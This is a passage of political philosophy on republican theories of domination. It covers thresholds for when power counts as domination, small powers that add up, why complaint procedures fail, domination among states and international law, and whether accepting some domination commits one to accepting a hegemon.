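Pettit sets his threshold at the basic liberties, which is why the care home's owner may choose Ines's apron without dominating her as a person. Other theorists set it elsewhere, and their purposes differ. According to Lazar, some use a threshold to decide which domination to tackle first, while others use one to decide what counts as domination at all. A person just below the threshold has a lower-priority complaint of domination on the first approach and no such complaint on the second.

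### What people need

In a 2010 article on global justice, Laborde wrote that domination is always an evil but is "a tragedy when it results in the denial of basic human capabilities". Her list of these capabilities is vague, though Lazar says it includes at least health and subsistence. Laborde wants global justice to begin with agents who could deny people these capabilities. On this view, a landowner who controls the only clean well in a district would be a higher priority than a bank that can dictate a rich country's budget.

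Laborde's threshold marks the most urgent domination, but less urgent domination is still objectionable. Enroth, in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, quotes her as saying that non-domination also gives strong reasons for "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states". So even if Laborde would help the hungry first, a people with enough to eat can still object to foreign domination.

The political theorist Ian Shapiro sets a higher standard. He thinks people need enough security, nutrition, health and education to become effective adults in their economy and to participate fully in a democracy. Suppose a law guaranteed slaves food and medicine but left everything else to their masters. On a thin reading of Laborde's standard, the slaves' case would become less urgent, though hardly anyone would call them much freer. They would still fall far short of Shapiro's standard because they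 could not take part in politics.

Shapiro also denies that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he hits only black children. Shapiro thinks the bully dominates only the black children. Pettit can say that the bully dominates all the smaller children, and that the black children have the further complaint that he is likely to hit them.

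Thresholds based on need leave out power over what people merely want. Laborde describes a lovestruck tennis student who would do anything for his instructor, though she may not know it. She could order him about, but she has no power over his health or livelihood. Tom O'Shea, who has written about domination in medicine and at work, similarly holds that the power to withhold what someone needs can dominate him, but not the power to withhold what he only strongly wants.

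### How much the powerful could demand

In his 2015 work on cheap domination, Christopher McCammon imagines a neighbour who owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles. People who like to swim will stay on his good side and do him small favours. McCammon argues that this is domination under Lovett's definition, because the swimmers would lose something by falling out with the owner and no rules control whom he lets in. He thinks the definition therefore needs replacing.

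His solution depends on how much the powerful party could demand. People give in to a demand when refusing would leave them worse off than complying. If losing the pool would make a swimmer worse off by 10 units, its owner can get favours that make her worse off by up to 10. A gangster who would burn down a shop can get almost anything from the shopkeeper, whatever the shopkeeper's wishes and reasons. McCammon calls this impositional power. He thinks it amounts to domination to the extent that its holder is "deliberatively isolated", meaning that he need consider only his own view of what to do. A judge who has to hear the defendant's lawyer and follow the law is not isolated.

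McCammon's threshold depends on how hard it is for the person to refuse, whatever the reason, so it can include people who already have everything they need. Lazar imagines bankers who have large, guaranteed salaries but whose boss divides up the Christmas bonuses as he likes. Out of greed and rivalry, they dress like him, laugh at his jokes and vote as he votes. Lazar thinks the boss does dominate them, but that we shouldn't care very much. He also thinks McCammon may well have to count them as dominated too. That would be awkward for McCammon, who wanted to exclude morally trivial cases.

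### Power that society supports

Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, draws her line between kinds of power rather than amounts. She holds that only someone with a robust capacity to interfere can dominate others. A mugger in an empty park has what she calls an opportunistic capacity, which he loses when somebody turns up who would stop him. A robust capacity would survive such changes because it rests on laws, norms and habits that give some people a lower standing than others.

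Whether the mugger dominates anyone therefore depends on the society around the park. If the police and courts would pursue him whoever he robbed, he is dangerous but dominates nobody. If men rob women with impunity, he dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, although he could shoot either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaver. He has power over the slaver for the moment, but the law still treats him as property.

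Gädeke has two main reasons for not counting ordinary muggers as dominators. First, no state can make crime impossible, so if every criminal opportunity counted as domination, even the best state could only make domination unlikely, and non-domination would mean little more than a low risk of interference. Second, she thinks a theory that treats all muggings alike can't explain what is wrong with a racist or sexist society. Her view requires other people to uphold the dominator's power, at least by tolerating it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so strong that it would need no such support, and thinks no single human agent could acquire such power.

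Pettit still holds that a mugger dominates his victim. Gädeke agrees that the mugger wrongs his victim and restricts her choices, so the disagreement is partly about the word "domination". But her threshold also includes cases that Pettit's and Laborde's leave out, such as a cab driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person standing behind. Nobody has a basic interest in catching a particular cab, and the person may not want it much, but Gädeke sees an entrenched hierarchy in the driver's choice.

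Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that her theory is really about social hierarchy. He argues that refusing someone a lift doesn't interfere with that person's choice, and that in such cases it can be hard to say who the dominator is. He is probably right about the label, but the person refused the lift still has a serious complaint, and a threshold of basic needs wouldn't cover it.

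### What makes a hierarchy less objectionable

Kolodny's own theory doesn't make every inequality of power objectionable. His clearest cases of objectionable hierarchy are bondage and caste, and he calls features that make a relationship less like them "tempering factors". Icardi (2025) lists several in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. An inequality may arise by chance in a single encounter, or be easy to leave. It may hold only in a certain place and time, as between a flight attendant and the passengers, or cover only certain matters, as between a teacher and students. A review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the two people may "stand as equals" in some other recognised relationship. For example, a manager and a worker might have equal votes as citizens.

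Escapability and limits on content correspond to two of Lazar's dimensions, exit costs and range. Duration is a useful addition, since few aeroplane passengers mind obeying the crew for three hours, even though they can't leave in mid-air.

Kolodny says that inequalities are "not a bad, or less of a bad" when tempering factors are present, which leaves open whether there is a threshold or only a scale. He admits that these factors are mostly missing from people's relation to the state, which is permanent, wide-ranging and almost inescapable. He therefore adds conditions for the state, including that officials have no more discretion than their job requires and that citizens can hold them to account.

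Icardi doubts that the factors are always a reliable guide. Suppose an employer offers an unemployed person a job with very low pay and terrible conditions. They have met only once, the employer can demand nothing of him at any other time, and in principle he can refuse. The encounter seems well tempered, yet it looks like exploitation. Part of the explanation may be that other employers will make him much the same offer, so he remains in the same position even if he refuses this one.

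### Small powers that add up

O'Shea coined the term "micro-domination" for powers over someone that are each too minor to contest in a court or tribunal but that together greatly affect her life. His example is a psychiatric ward where the nurses decide things like when a patient may use the phone and whom she may spend time with. One patient described these as "mundane, routine, noncrisis kinds of matters". No single decision does serious harm, but together they undermine patients' standing as the nurses' equals, and patients can find them stifling.

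Lazar extends the idea to a single power that someone uses repeatedly. He imagines a factory where we care above all about lasting physical injury. The employer can't make anyone work in conditions that might injure her by the end of a shift, but every week he decides who gets the most repetitive tasks on the production line. A week of these tasks is harmless, but a career of them without a break will injure a worker's body. The employer's power is below the threshold if we consider only what he can do this week, but well above it over twenty years.

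Suppose a committee of republicans audits the ward, checking for each of the nurses' powers whether a patient subject to it could still look a nurse in the eye. The powers to decide when she has dinner and when she goes to bed both pass. The power to decide when she may use the toilet is a harder case, but Lazar thinks it might pass too. The committee finds nothing wrong with any single power, even though together they give the nurses control over the patient from morning to night.

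Pettit could readily agree with Lazar that the ward is objectionable, since a patient subject to all these powers may well fail the eyeball test. The problem arises when people apply a threshold in practice. Legislators often debate police powers one proposal at a time, and a union may campaign against a single power of employers, so they may never consider the combined effect of all the powers.

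One might reply that Pettit is interested in a person's overall status across all her relationships. Lazar accepts this in principle. But Pettit also wants special protections for wives, employees and debtors, and drafting those protections requires examining particular relationships and often particular powers.

Even an auditor who examines a whole relationship can't see how long it will last, so at any given moment domination that will never do much harm looks the same as domination that hasn't done its harm yet. Not all young people in fast food move on to better jobs. If they did, there would be some force to the familiar American argument that low pay and poor protection are acceptable there because the jobs are brief. Nobody can tell in advance which of today's delivery riders will still be delivering meals in twenty years. Neo-republicans have a partial answer, because their theory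 concerns what a power allows its holder to do. The auditor can consider what the factory's employer would be able to do to a worker over a whole career, however long each worker actually stays.

Small powers that add up are a bigger problem for thresholds that define domination than for those that set priorities, because a case wrongly given low priority still counts as domination. Lazar also distrusts the intuitions people use to rule out trivial cases. Republicans once complained when governments treated citizens like slaves, or men like women, but considered the treatment of actual slaves and women harmless or even good for them.

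### Why complaint procedures fail

Neo-republicans rely heavily on contestation, and one might expect the patient to complain if the ward became unbearable. Lazar compares complaint procedures to fire alarms, because the authorities investigate only after somebody raises the alarm. This is cheaper than sending out inspectors, and it directs attention to cases that somebody minds about. But raising the alarm takes time, causes worry and risks reprisal. If people put up with some domination for these reasons, it would seem to be only the mildest kind.

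Micro-domination is the exception. Suppose each of a nurse's decisions causes a patient 1 unit of annoyance, filing a complaint takes effort equivalent to 20 units, and the nurse makes 300 such decisions a year. Challenging any one decision isn't worth the effort, so the patient never complains, and the annoyance adds up to 300 units over the year. A single complaint about the whole pattern would be well worth making, but complaint procedures almost always require a particular decision to complain about.

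The same reasoning applies to workers who could leave. Alex Gourevitch, a historian of labour republicanism, calls the threat to quit "a kind of nuclear option" that isn't credible in minor disagreements. A worker whose boss interferes in many petty ways may never find any one of them serious enough to threaten to quit over. She might eventually lose patience and challenge the whole pattern, but a system of protection can't depend on that.

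One of the remedies Lazar proposes is to make complaining less burdensome, by allowing anonymous reports, by not charging claimants, or by guaranteeing an income to people who lose their jobs. The UK Supreme Court found in 2017 that higher employment tribunal fees had particularly deterred claims for small sums. Reducing the burden would help, but on the figures above it would have to fall from 20 to below 1 before the patient would challenge a single decision. A procedure that let her complain about the pattern of decisions would help even if the burden stayed at 20.

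Lazar also recommends supplementing alarms with snap inspections, which don't depend on anyone complaining. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, the political scientists who first drew this contrast, wrote of police patrols, but Lazar changed the image because many citizens experience those patrols as a source of domination. Inspectors are expensive and can check only a sample of cases, and they would have to avoid the committee's mistake of going down a list.

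His more ambitious proposal is workplace democracy. If workers help decide what powers a manager has, they can refuse to create a post whose petty powers would together be stifling. Even in a weak system, where they only elect representatives, they vote regularly and anonymously, whether or not anyone has a particular grievance. Pettit and Lovett have put more emphasis on making it easier to leave a job.

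On Lazar's argument, workplace democracy has an advantage over complaints and resignations, though he grants that it doesn't solve every problem. Someone may keep an odd concern to herself in a meeting to save goodwill for a more important vote. A majority could also vote to leave the repetitive tasks to the newest workers. Democracy suits the factory better than the ward, where many patients are too ill to take part or will leave before the next election, so an inspector who spends a whole day there may protect them best.

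### Judging the whole relationship

Lazar thinks we almost certainly can't do without thresholds, and his argument doesn't require us to give them up. Wherever the line is, we should apply it to everything one party can do to the other for as long as the relationship could last. This is easiest with McCammon's line, because he already considers what someone could demand across a wide range of matters. Laborde's priority on health would cover the factory too, provided we count a worker's health over her whole career.

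Small powers can also combine in ways that simple addition doesn't capture. A nurse who controls only the phone can delay a patient's call to her sister, and one who controls only visits can delay the sister's visit. A nurse who controls both can keep the patient from telling anyone outside what happens on the ward. If she controls twenty small comforts, she can punish a complaint about one by withholding any of the others. Twenty people who each control one comfort can do this only if they work together.

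But dividing power among many people doesn't always help. When cab after cab drives past the same person, each driver has only slight power over her for a few seconds, but she meets the same treatment across the city. Other small powers remain minor even when combined. A hundred neighbours could each refuse to lend someone a screwdriver, and he would only need to buy one.

A person can have good reason to refuse a new power over them even if, as is often true, it is no worse than those already in the relationship. Suppose that nineteen small powers together fall just short of the threshold. A twentieth may bring the total over it, even if it is no greater than the first, so a patient who put up with nineteen can consistently refuse the twentieth.

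But accumulation also casts doubt on what people have already accepted. If the nineteen powers arrived one at a time over several years, the patient may have agreed to each without ever considering them together, and the total may have become intolerable at the twelfth. The same doubt applies to the second premise of the argument from existing domination, that most people accept the present order. People may accept each power that strong states have without having asked what those powers amount to together. Someone who does ask might conclude that she was wrong to accept the total, just as the patient might refuse the twentieth power and demand an end to several of the first nineteen.

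## How the theory applies to states

To judge the combined powers of strong states, we need to know when one state dominates another and why that is bad. The second question is difficult because Pettit thinks that only individuals matter in the end. He treats states and companies as agents, but *The Globalized Republican Ideal* says that dominating such a body is not bad in itself. If a bank has a property company in its power, for example, nobody needs to feel sorry for the company. Domination among states must therefore be bad because it is bad for people.

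### What citizens lose

For Pettit, the harm is that citizens lose control over their own government. If an outsider can stop the state from adopting certain laws, its citizens no longer fully control it, and they live partly under the outsider's will.

Suppose parliament in Ines's country is about to make tribunals give unfairly dismissed workers their jobs back. Companies from a larger neighbouring country own many of the care homes, and the neighbour's government signals that it would stop buying fruit from Ines's country if the bill passed. Parliament drops the bill. Ines can still vote, march and take her own government to court, but the neighbour's government in effect made the decision. She can't put the loss down to tough luck, because it was imposed by a will that she and her fellow citizens have no share in directing.

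Skinner makes the connection even tighter. *Free States for Free Citizens!?* quotes him as saying that you can live as a freeman "if and only if you live in a free state". Enroth reports Skinner's definition of a free state as one that depends on no will except that of its whole citizen body. Pettit's version is easier to apply to a particular case, since one can ask which laws the citizens wanted and couldn't have.

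Not every outside constraint is objectionable. A state that joins a fishing treaty accepts a limit it endorses, much as Andrea did when she handed over the keys to her drinks cupboard. But nobody in Ines's country endorsed the limit the neighbour imposed by threatening the fruit trade.

The argument also implies that foreign domination takes more control from some peoples than from others. A dictator's subjects have no control over his laws, so they lose none when a foreign power vetoes one. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit reserves the claim to non-domination for states that represent their people, a restriction that Gädeke disputes in *The Domination of States* (2016). But representation is also a matter of degree, and Pettit admits that even the best existing states fall somewhat short of proper popular control. It seems to follow that the less a government represents its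 people, the less they lose to a foreign master. That is hard to accept, and it ignores the possibility that the foreign master keeps the dictator in office.

### Interference, invigilation and intimidation

Pettit's 2010 article describes three ways one state can control another. The most visible is interference. A strong state can invade a weaker one, impose sanctions on it, or threaten to keep it out of important international bodies and agreements. Sanctions replace an option with a costlier one. In an example from Pettit's later paper, a state under sanctions can still annex a territory, but only by bearing the economic cost. Agents other than states can also interfere. A church may threaten a people with excommunication, a company may threaten to relocate unless the government cuts its taxes, and an international agency may withhold help.

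Under invigilation, a strong state might watch its neighbour's elections and step in only if a party it opposed won. Intimidation works through what the weaker side believes. Parties stop nominating candidates the strong state might dislike, and ministries stop drafting laws that might annoy it. This can go on for years after the strong state has stopped paying attention.

A list of invasions and sanctions is therefore a poor guide to who dominates whom. A government that has learnt to avoid every unwelcome policy gives its powerful neighbour nothing to punish, so the most severe domination may look the most peaceful. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, observes the same thing about multinational companies, which often don't have to threaten a government because it adjusts its policy to what they might do.

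It is hard to prove that a government dropped a labour law because it feared a powerful neighbour, since it may have decided that the law was a bad idea. But domination depends on the neighbour's power, not on the government's reason for dropping the law. Evidence about that power, such as data on trade, weapons and alliances, will usually be easier to get than evidence about why a cabinet changed its mind.

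### Sovereign liberties

No state can be free to do whatever it likes if others are to be free too. Pettit therefore gives peoples a counterpart of the basic liberties, called sovereign liberties, which are the choices that every people could make at once without harming the others. They exclude putting military, economic or diplomatic pressure on another people, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. They also exclude emptying shared fishing grounds, adding to climate change and encouraging antibiotic resistance. A state has no sovereign liberty to oppress its own people either.

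Pettit's list of sovereign liberties is much shorter than the one rulers had under the order that followed the Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century, when a prince could do more or less as he wished within his borders. Annexation is not on Pettit's list, so countries that use sanctions to stop an annexation interfere with the annexing state but don't make its people unfree.

The exception for retaliation is a weak point, since strong states usually present their sanctions as retaliation. A third party has to judge who offended first.

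It can also be hard to tell whether a choice belongs on the list of sovereign liberties. Setting company tax seems to belong because every country can set its own rate, but a country with a rate near zero attracts profits from everywhere else. If all countries try to undercut one another, none may end up with the rate its citizens want. A common minimum rate would work like the rules of debate at a meeting, restricting every state but leaving most with more control over their budgets. Pettit expects states to settle such questions only through long argument and compromise.

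### The straight-talk test and its proviso

Pettit thinks there is no abstract measure of how secure a people must be in these choices to count as free, so he again proposes an intuitive test. A people passes the straight-talk test if its representatives can deal frankly with those of other peoples and other powerful bodies. Nobody should have to use "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" or be entitled to talk like a master.

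He concedes that the test is less vivid than the eyeball test. Diplomats are guarded by profession, so how they talk proves little, though there are exceptions. Varda's article on whether globalisation's interference with a polity is ever just opens with a 2020 post by the businessman Elon Musk: "We will coup whoever we want! Deal with it." As with the eyeball test, people's reasons are a better guide than their manner. In the fruit dispute, the question is whether the minister from Ines's country could tell the neighbour's minister that labour law was none of his business without putting the harvest at risk.

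The test has a proviso that the eyeball test lacks. Nothing should block straight talking, "or at least nothing that is remediable over the long haul". An obstacle that nobody could remove even in the long run doesn't count. For instance, no international order could give Luxembourg as many people as Germany, so the test doesn't require equal populations.

This is a sensible limit on what an international order has to achieve, but it is odd as part of a test of freedom, because a master whom nobody could remove would still be a master. If a giant neighbour has uncontrolled power over a small country, then by Pettit's own definition it dominates that country, even if nobody can do anything about it. It would be more consistent to say that the small country is unfree but that the international order isn't at fault for the part of its weakness that nobody can cure, though Pettit's wording suggests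 that such a country would pass the test.

The proviso may excuse less than it appears to. Size and geography hardly change, but they give one state power over another only in combination with armies, trade and the indifference of everyone else, which do change. In 1900 most Europeans would probably have thought colonial rule in Africa permanent, but by 1980 it had almost entirely ended. Nobody today can say with much confidence what states will be able to remedy in a hundred years.

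### Forums, coalitions and a ruling that a strong state ignored

Pettit assumes that the world will stay divided into states, because a state that gave up its territory would only be handing it to another. Instead of a world state, he proposes coalitions of weaker states and international forums where states have to defend their actions with reasons that others recognise.

The forums rely partly on states' hypocrisy. Pettit points out that most states claim to want a world of equally free peoples, even when they plainly don't act on it. Other states can hold them to that claim, and a state that shows it doesn't care loses esteem and therefore some influence. That loss matters, but a state can decide to accept it.

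In the 1980s, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and for supporting the Contras, who were fighting to overthrow its government. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and withdrew from the case. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court held that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. The United States didn't pay. The United Nations Charter allows a country in Nicaragua's position to turn to the Security Council, but the United States vetoed a resolution there calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after a change of government.

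Nicaragua had most of what contestation requires, including the facts, a forum, independent judges and a legally binding ruling, but nobody could make the United States obey it. The US Congress restrained the president for a while by cutting off military aid to the Contras in 1984, but it restored the aid in 1986. Nicaraguans had no more control over Congress than the colonists in the earlier example had over the ministry that supervised their governor.

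Pettit recognises that strong states may have undue influence over international bodies, and says that weaker states may therefore need to combine instead of relying on those bodies alone. As an invented example, suppose a strong state would gain 10 by forcing a small country to drop a law, and each small country can inflict a loss of 3 on it by closing its ports. One country can't deter the strong state, but four acting together would inflict a loss of 12. If one of the four stays out, the loss falls to 9 and the strong state goes ahead. Closing its ports also hurts the small country, so each member has a reason to leave it to the others. A coalition of seven could lose three members and still deter the strong state.

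A coalition therefore has to be large, or its members have to commit themselves in advance. If it is well organised, it can also become a dominator. Pettit's 2010 chapter *Legitimate International Institutions* notes that international agencies can dominate states, just as states can dominate individuals. Pettit's answer is that these agencies should pursue only policies, and use only procedures, that fit standards all their members can recognise. But to be of much use to Nicaragua, an agency must be too strong for any great power to ignore, and an agency strong enough to collect reparations from the United States would also have a lot of power over Nicaragua.

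### The benevolent world policeman

In the 2010 article, Pettit rejects relying on a single decent state to keep all the others in order when courts can't make strong states obey. He rejects this however good that state's intentions are. A state that could overrule every other, perhaps because of a lead in AI, would be the most unconstrained source of domination in the world, because it would have no equal and no coalition could penalize it enough to deter it. Using the figures above, suppose that each of 190 other countries could impose a penalty of only 0.05. Even if they all acted together, the total penalty would be 9.5, which is less than the 10 the dominant state would gain.

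Pettit also thinks such a state would hardly ever need to interfere. Other governments would know what it could do, find out what it wanted and mostly do that. Decades might pass without wars or sanctions, but the other states would still be dominated, as the slaves of a kindly master are.

A defender of a world policeman can reply that the policeman would protect small states from regional bullies. That would be a real gain, and Pettit's theory allows for it, just as it allows that a benevolent despot could protect his subjects from one another while dominating them all. Ines's country might pass its labour law, because the neighbour would no longer dare to threaten its fruit exports. But the country could never resist the policeman, as it sometimes could the neighbour, and it would be safe from the neighbour only as long as the policeman chose to protect it.

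It wouldn't help much if the policeman were a democracy. Its own voters might keep it in check, but people in other countries can't vote there. The policeman could also agree to obey an international court. If other countries could enforce the court's rulings, the objection would be much weaker, but they could do that only if the policeman were much less powerful than the proposal assumes.

Pettit takes the same position on foreign aid. A single generous state could make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill, so he wants states to give aid and protection jointly. He also wants the help to enable the receiving state to function on its own again.

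### What makes a state free

Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation gives states and other bodies new opportunities to dominate states, which exposes the citizens of those states to domination too. For them, a seat at the United Nations and the absence of foreign troops don't make a state free. Ronzoni describes countries that are independent and hold regular elections, but whose most important decisions are in practice made elsewhere. Her clearest example is a government that must accept harsh reforms from the International Monetary Fund in exchange for a rescue. She also describes companies that press poor countries to keep labour standards low, then threaten to move there from countries with higher standards.

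Unlike some republicans, she doesn't want a world government, because she thinks citizens can control and monitor a state much more easily than a distant global authority. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, gives another reason republicans tend to favour states. They have traditionally believed that free institutions depend on virtuous and patriotic citizens, and he thinks this biases their thought towards the status quo more than either side of the debate has recognised.

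Ronzoni wants to change the status quo. She draws on the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that democracy, national independence and fully global markets can't all exist together. She would prefer to give up some of the global market, for example through capital controls that many states adopt jointly. International institutions would have to be strong enough to protect every state's freedom without taking over states' powers. She likes the result of a 2017 survey that asked EU citizens to pick a metaphor for the Union. The most popular choice, ahead of a common home, a courtyard and a sinking ship, was an apartment building, where people keep their own homes but have to fix the roof together.

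Cooperation of this kind between states requires solidarity among peoples who want to remain separate. Ronzoni says such solidarity has existed before, when nineteenth-century European patriots helped one another against the old monarchies because each group wanted a republic at home. But those patriots had a common enemy, whereas countries that compete for the same factories can each gain by undercutting the others. Ronzoni admits that nobody will know whether such solidarity is possible until people try it.

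### Domination without a dominator

In 2011 the political theorist Mark Rigstad argued that Pettit's theory is less egalitarian in world politics than it promises to be. He objects, among other things, that Pettit recognises domination only when an identifiable agent imposes it, deliberately or through negligence, and so neglects structural domination. Suppose ten thousand investors each sell their bonds when parliament announces the new labour law. No one coordinates the sales or makes a threat, but the currency falls and parliament drops the bill. Ines loses the law, as she did when the neighbour threatened the fruit trade.

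Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, and that a structure matters because it makes domination by agents easier. This fits his answer to the problem of unorganised crowds, and it is plausible here, since after the currency falls the country may need a rescue loan, which would put it in a lender's power. But Pettit cared about the domination of states because it weakens citizens' control over their laws, and the ten thousand investors weaken that control too. He could reply that a drought also limits what a parliament can do, but a market in government bonds depends on rules that states have made and could change together. Ines has a complaint against the states that keep those rules in place, even if "domination" is the wrong word for it.

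Rigstad also thinks that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a self-sufficient state can secure its citizens' freedom. If a worker in a poor country sews shirts for a company based in a rich one, Pettit would mainly look to her own state to protect her, and to the international order to protect that state. Ronzoni defends this approach, arguing that such workers are often vulnerable precisely because companies have weakened their state's protections. But she acknowledges that many people have good reason never to have trusted their state. Strengthening that state might only increase its power to dominate them.

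### How hopeful to be about international law

Pettit admits in an early conference paper that he is "no expert on the institutions of the international domain" (quoted in Thomas 2015). In *"Globalising Sovereignty"?*, Thomas tests Pettit's assumptions against legal practice, mostly in international economic law, and the cases he cites suggest that Pettit is too hopeful.

Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a state to arbitration, but states can seldom start a case against the company. In 1997 Canada banned trade in a petrol additive made by the American firm Ethyl, which brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The following year Canada lifted the ban and paid Ethyl about $13 million, though a Canadian trade panel had also found against the ban. Cases like this may discourage other governments from regulating at all, which would be intimidation in Pettit's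 sense if they held back out of fear of a claim.

The arbitrators' awards are often easier to enforce than the ruling Nicaragua won. Under the main convention on investment disputes, the courts of every member state must treat an award of money like a final judgment of their own. A company can therefore pursue a weak state's assets around the world, while a weak state that wins against a superpower may get nothing. Strong states can also refuse to comply with arbitrators. In 2014 a tribunal awarded more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos, and Russia refused to pay.

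States agreed to these treaties, and Pettit regards a treaty as a constraint that a state can endorse. But Thomas notes that in the early 2000s a United Nations agency organised week-long rounds at which some of the world's poorest countries negotiated investment treaties in bulk. Their citizens probably had little control over what their governments signed. Pettit also says that people can consent to a relationship that then dominates them, and the same seems true of states.

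This does not refute the ideal of non-domination among peoples, but it does count against relying on more forums and treaties to achieve it, since these can transmit the power of strong states as easily as they restrain it.

### How much domination there is now

The theory implies that the present order contains a great deal of domination. Pettit writes that the actual world "falls far short" of free peoples dealing with one another as equals, and that people may have to aim for an approximation for the foreseeable future. Ronzoni ranks domination across borders among the most pressing problems of justice. If any degree of domination reduces freedom, as Pettit maintains, hardly any people is entirely free. So on this theory, the first premise of the argument from existing domination, that some states have uncontrolled power over others, is true.

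It is less certain how many peoples fall below the threshold, because nobody has applied the straight-talk test country by country and the proviso about the long haul would make the results hard to agree on. In any case, the differences between countries are large. Canada, for example, gave up its ban on a petrol additive, but no foreign power mined its harbours.

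## Whether accepting some domination commits one to accepting more

Some states do have uncontrolled power over others, so the argument from existing domination depends mainly on its fourth premise, that anyone who accepts one arrangement even though it dominates can't consistently reject another on the ground that it dominates. One could defend this premise in at least four ways, by arguing that both arrangements involve the same kind of wrong, that no sharp line separates them, that people already accept domination for the sake of order, or that people must live with what they can't remove.

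All four defences depend on what it means to accept something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Václav Havel's example of a grocer in Soviet-era Czechoslovakia who puts pro-regime slogans in his shop window. He cooperates with the regime and even extends its reach a little, but he may hate it, and he could object to a harsher one without contradicting himself. A small country whose ministers praise a superpower at summits may be in the same position. The argument applies only to people who sincerely judge the present order, including its domination, to be good enough. There are probably more of them in strong countries than in weak ones.

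### The same kind of wrong

According to the consistency version of the argument, domination is a single kind of wrong and should be judged the same way wherever it occurs. So if a superpower's domination of its neighbours isn't enough reason to reject the present order, hegemony can't be rejected just because the hegemon dominates everyone.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that any domination is enough to condemn an arrangement, because they must then condemn the present order too. It doesn't concern people who willingly do so, since they never accepted that order. Those who do accept it can't reject hegemony solely because it would be domination.

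But the same objection can apply to two things and be decisive against only one. A driver who pays £5 to cross a bridge can consistently refuse to pay £500 because of the cost. Similarly, if domination comes in degrees, someone can reject hegemony because it dominates and accept the present order because it dominates less.

A second reply draws on Pettit's distinction between the domination of a choice and the domination of a person. Pettit begins his 2026 paper by saying that the domination of a choice may always be pro tanto bad, but he concludes that domination is objectionable "only to the extent that it affects the basic liberties" and makes people too insecure to relate as equals. These statements don't quite agree. If the later one is right, a person who puts up with milder domination hasn't accepted anything objectionable, so she has accepted no wrong that hegemony could resemble.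 If the earlier one is right, she has accepted something bad that other considerations outweighed. In either case, she isn't committed to accepting domination that affects the basic liberties or, for a people, the sovereign liberties.

The second reply is available only to people who accept just the milder forms of domination. Someone who tolerates a strong country's power to threaten a neighbour's fruit exports can probably use it. Someone who also thinks it was acceptable for the United States to mine Nicaragua's harbours and ignore the court's ruling cannot. She must either argue that hegemony would be worse still or withdraw her approval. So the consistency version does work against some people, especially comfortable citizens of powerful states who have never asked what their acceptance covers.

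### No sharp line, therefore no line

On the continuum version of the argument, hegemony would involve more domination than the present order, but a long series of small steps could lead from one to the other. At each step a strong state would gain a little more power over one more policy of one more country. No single step seems large enough to make an acceptable order unacceptable, so on this view anyone who accepts the present order must also accept hegemony.

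The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose one state's complete domination of all others would be intolerable. Reducing its power a little wouldn't make it tolerable, and neither would reducing it a little more, so after enough steps the present order must be intolerable too. Since the same principle can be used to show both that hegemony is acceptable and that the present order is not, it can't help anyone choose between them.

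Suppose the argument has a thousand steps, and someone is 99.9% sure that each one makes no difference to the verdict. If her doubts about the steps are independent, her confidence that none of them makes a difference is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. She can therefore find every step very plausible and still reasonably think the conclusion is false.

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, as with the compensation that a tribunal might award Ines. For the continuum version to succeed, the present order and hegemony would both have to lie in the unclear area, or on the same side of it. A chain of small steps between them does not establish either.

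A person who thinks that domination matters by degree doesn't need a threshold to accept some domination and reject more. Suppose she thinks an international order is worth having if its benefits outweigh its domination. The benefits are worth 5, and the domination in the present order counts 3 against it. If domination gradually rises to 7 while the benefits stay the same, she will change her mind somewhere around 5. Each increase gives her a little more reason to object, and the one that changes her mind is no different in kind from the others. She may find it hard to say exactly when the domination outweighs the benefits, since neither can be measured precisely, but she can easily tell that the order is worth having at 3 and not at 7.

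If no single increase in domination is worth fighting, governments may drift into a condition that all of them would have refused at the outset, much as the patient on the psychiatric ward agreed to one petty power after another. This risk is a good reason for states to agree early on a definite limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, rather than to accept whatever the increases lead to.

### Domination for the sake of order

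The trade-off version of the argument is that people who already accept some domination in exchange for order can't object in principle to accepting more domination for more order. Strong states keep some of the peace, patrol some of the sea lanes and hold some regional aggressors in check, and most people think this is worth a certain amount of domination. A hegemon might keep more of the peace.

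Neo-republicans want citizens to control the state, so they don't think citizens must accept domination by it in exchange for protection. The state is the usual model for that exchange, but it supports the case for a powerful international body only if those subject to the body control it, and other states would not control a hegemon.

Pettit distinguishes between protection from one's neighbours and protection from one's rulers, two goods that a defender of hegemony conflates. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he writes that a benevolent colonial government might protect people so well that none of them need fear another. Their rulers would still dominate them, which Pettit calls public domination. In a footnote, he admits that this raises the question of how to rank the two goods. Somebody who cared much more about protection from neighbours could coherently prefer the colonial government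 to a weak republic full of petty tyrants, so the trade-off version can't be dismissed as confused.

Such conflicts are common in republican thinking about the world. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, names three aims that often conflict: avoiding too much concentrated power, bringing informal power under institutional control, and encouraging active, vigilant citizens. A hegemon might be very good at controlling informal power, for example by forcing multinational companies to pay their taxes everywhere, but it would do so by concentrating power to an extreme degree. Ronzoni concludes that global institutions require careful balancing, and says that, other things being equal, republicans shouldn't pursue one aim and neglect the others.

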